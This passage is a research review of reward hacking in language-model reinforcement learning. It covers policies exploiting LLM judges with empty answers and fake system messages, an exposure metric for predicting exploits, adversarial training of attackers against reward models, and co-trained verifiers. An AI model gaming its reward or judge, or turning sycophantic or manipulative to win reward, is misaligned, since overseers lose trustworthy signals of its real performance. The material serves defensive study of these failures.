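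Developers can estimate both rates before training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy at each difficulty level and tested each judge on 471 problems with an example of each pattern.

### The experiment

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the judges compared its answers to math problems with the correct ones. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and unsupported claims of correctness. The original policy produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses.

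They therefore fine-tuned three copies of the policy on data that included the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one copy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third, with the levels rotated across patterns. This let the researchers vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's tendency to accept it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 GRPO steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three policies and two difficulty levels. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without the added patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when, in two evaluations in a row, the share of outputs that showed it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points.

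Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table shows how often the top-ranked pattern on each measure was the first one exploited.

| Measure taken before training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| How often the judge wrongly accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 |

In five of these runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest product of the two rates, but not the highest value on either rate alone. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

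The judges included Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier and its base model. The fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and the base model in only one. Both verifiers were tested with the same three starting policies, so the difference came from the verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, and the base model on 13%. The base model's highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the run where a policy exploited it.

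Lyu and colleagues also tested predictions that they had recorded before training. In each of six further runs, they added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the separate rates predicted different orders. The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first every time. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time until exploitation, so they could also predict when it would happen. Exploitation came earlier than predicted in all six runs, for example at step 60 instead of 82, but within the expected range.

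The experiment is somewhat artificial because the patterns were added deliberately, but similar contamination can occur by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes six models distilled on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also finds that the effect of training depends on the starting policy. When hacks made up half of the initially accepted responses, correctness fell throughout training. When they made up 30%, correctness rose before falling, and at 10% it was still rising when the experiment ended. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports more hacking when the same exploit works on more prompts, which may be why empty answers are so dangerous.

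### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with added patterns, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The original policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven.

The main reason is that GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. If one of eight responses to a hard problem is a trick that fools the judge, and the seven honest attempts all fail, the trick gets an advantage of 2.65. On an easier problem where five of the seven honest attempts also succeed, the same trick gets only 0.58. In the experiment, a successful trick had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The researchers calculate that the ratio would still be about 2 if GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation.

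To spread, a trick also has to succeed more often than the policy's ordinary responses. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. A trick that works 61% of the time therefore raises the acceptance rate a lot on hard problems but not on easy ones. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but never spread.

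The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, the results suggest that auditors should test with problems as hard as the ones they plan to use in training.

### What an audit misses

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In four of the six runs with two added patterns, the policy first exploited the one that fooled the judge less often. In three of those four, the other pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps later and had taken over by step 300. Once most responses use the first pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's success rate, and only a pattern that fools the judge more often can spread. Auditors should therefore also worry about rare patterns that nearly always fool the judge.

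Blocking one trick may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

An audit also can't measure patterns that nobody has thought to look for, or that the starting policy never produces. In the Meta and Yale study, for example, sampling the original Llama model would probably not have revealed the manipulative strategy it learned later.

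Even a known pattern that doesn't appear in 4,000 samples could have an exposure of up to 0.19. If the relationship between exposure and timing held that far, such a pattern would spread after about 1,500 steps. These runs lasted only 300 steps, but a longer run might reach that point. A larger policy might also find tricks that this small one could not.

### Training a model to attack the classifier

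Some flaws are easy to repair once researchers know about them. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. They then trained new verifiers on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though none were in its training data. On ordinary answers, it agreed with GPT-4o as closely as an earlier model trained without the fragments did.

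Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a study led by NVIDIA, describe a method called Adv-RM that can find flaws nobody has listed in advance. They use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a policy that looks for bad responses to which a classifier gives high scores. To tell whether a response is bad without asking people, they use a second reward model. The attacker's reward is

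attack reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

as long as the target scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the reward is the target's score minus a large constant. In the experiments λ was about 10 and the constant was 25.

Suppose the average ordinary response scores 0. A response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 earns the attacker a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. A good response that both models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18. A response that the target scores at −1 earns −26. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores far below average.

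The researchers attacked three classifiers that ranked highly on RewardBench. For each classifier, human annotators compared 50 of the attacker's responses with alternatives that the classifier had scored lower. They judged the attack successful for 100% of the responses with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% with a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation.

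For the repair, the researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter classifiers. They paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with better-than-average ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary response in each pair as preferred, and retrained the classifier from scratch. Then they attacked the new classifier and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks.

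Policies trained with the repaired classifier kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In a test with a gold evaluator, the repair raised the policy's best score only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. The classifier's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, which barely reflected the difference in training.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives a stronger example of that mismatch. Its most heavily repaired reward model did worse than the original on ordinary held-out data, but a language-model judge still preferred the policies trained with it.

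Adv-RM takes 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. Like an ensemble, Adv-RM also misses any flaw that its reward models share, because the attacker gets no reward for a response that both models overrate.

### New flaws after a repair

Even if an attack on a reward model fails, a policy trained against that model may still find flaws to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a classifier trained on psychologists' preferences to train a policy for clinical counseling. They identified 20 habits that the classifier seemed to reward, such as asking questions with several parts. They then retrained the classifier on the roughly 30,000 original preference pairs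 plus about 15,000 new pairs that penalized these habits.

The repair barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a test set, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy still exploited the repaired model, mostly in different ways. Another round might have helped, since the experiment included only one repair, whereas Adv-RM attacks the classifier again after each one.

Dynalize leaves the classifier unchanged and adds penalties while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may add a description of a new unwanted behavior to a list. A smaller model checks every response for the behaviors on the list, and each one it finds lowers that response's reward by 0.5.

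| Reward | Counseling score | Story-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Classifier with penalties | 3.84 | 60.8 |

These scores come from late in training. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselor's replies eventually started with the same word, and nearly every story contained the same science-fiction term, whatever the prompt. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the counseling conversations, which could have favored Dynalize, but Dynalize had a similar lead when a model from another company graded them. The method limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because it can penalize a habit only after the policy has started to show it.

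*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines an attacker with a detector. While the attacker looks for flaws in the reward model, the detector learns to recognize the attacker's responses from the reward model's internal state. During policy training, the detector lowers the reward for suspicious responses. An attacker that learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. Detectors trained on one kind of task also helped with others, so this approach may catch some exploits that nobody has tested for.

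### Updating the reward model alongside the policy

A more thorough approach is to keep training the reward model as the policy changes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues at Zhejiang University, 2025) does this for math, using a classifier that reads the question, the correct answer and the policy's response. After each GRPO update of the policy, it trains the classifier on new pairs of right and wrong responses with the Bradley-Terry loss.

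For the right response in each pair, the researchers choose one that a rule-based program marked correct. The program accepts only 63% of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, so the responses chosen this way are reliably labeled. A language model then rewrites the response to reach a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer is wrong.

The table shows each policy's average percent accuracy on five math tests. The paper reports an average of 38.9 for the Qwen policy trained with a frozen classifier, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.

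| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based program | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen classifier | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Classifier updated during training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen classifier, the Qwen policy collapsed after about 120 steps, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. The updates prevented the collapse without making the classifier less accurate. The collapse also shows that a policy can exploit a verifier that doesn't reason, despite xVerify's good results.

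However, Cooper beat the rule-based program by only about half a point and depends on that program for its labels. Its success may not carry over to stories and advice, which have no similar source of reliable, easily obtained labels.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found a benefit from joint training. As the policy improved, a frozen verifier made more and more mistakes, while one that continued to learn made fewer. Freezing the verifier lowered the policy's results on all five benchmarks.

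In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. This improved the model's first-attempt success rate on coding problems by up to 8.7% over standard reinforcement learning.

### How joint training becomes unstable

A verifier that learns from the policy's current responses can end up rejecting everything, because most of a weak policy's answers are wrong early in training and rejecting them all can earn a high reward. The verifier then gives the policy no useful guidance. *RL Tango* (2025) counters this by giving more weight to whichever kind of answer, right or wrong, is rarer.

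*CoVerRL* (2026) reports a collapse in training without known correct answers, where the policy's most common answer serves as the label. In one combination of existing methods, the verifier came to reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, and the accuracy of the policy's final answers fell from about 45% to almost zero. CoVerRL avoided the collapse by training the verifier on equal numbers of answers labeled right and wrong, and by using GRPO instead of PPO.

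The opposite failure can occur when one model both writes the responses and judges them. An update meant to improve its writing can also make it a more lenient judge, which raises its reward without improving its work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that training the judge on labeled examples does not fully prevent this, so the method also penalizes the model for approving responses that should fail.

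Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its reward model can also converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to recognize. They conclude that human preference data are still necessary, because rewards that a model generates for itself often do not produce a reliable judge.
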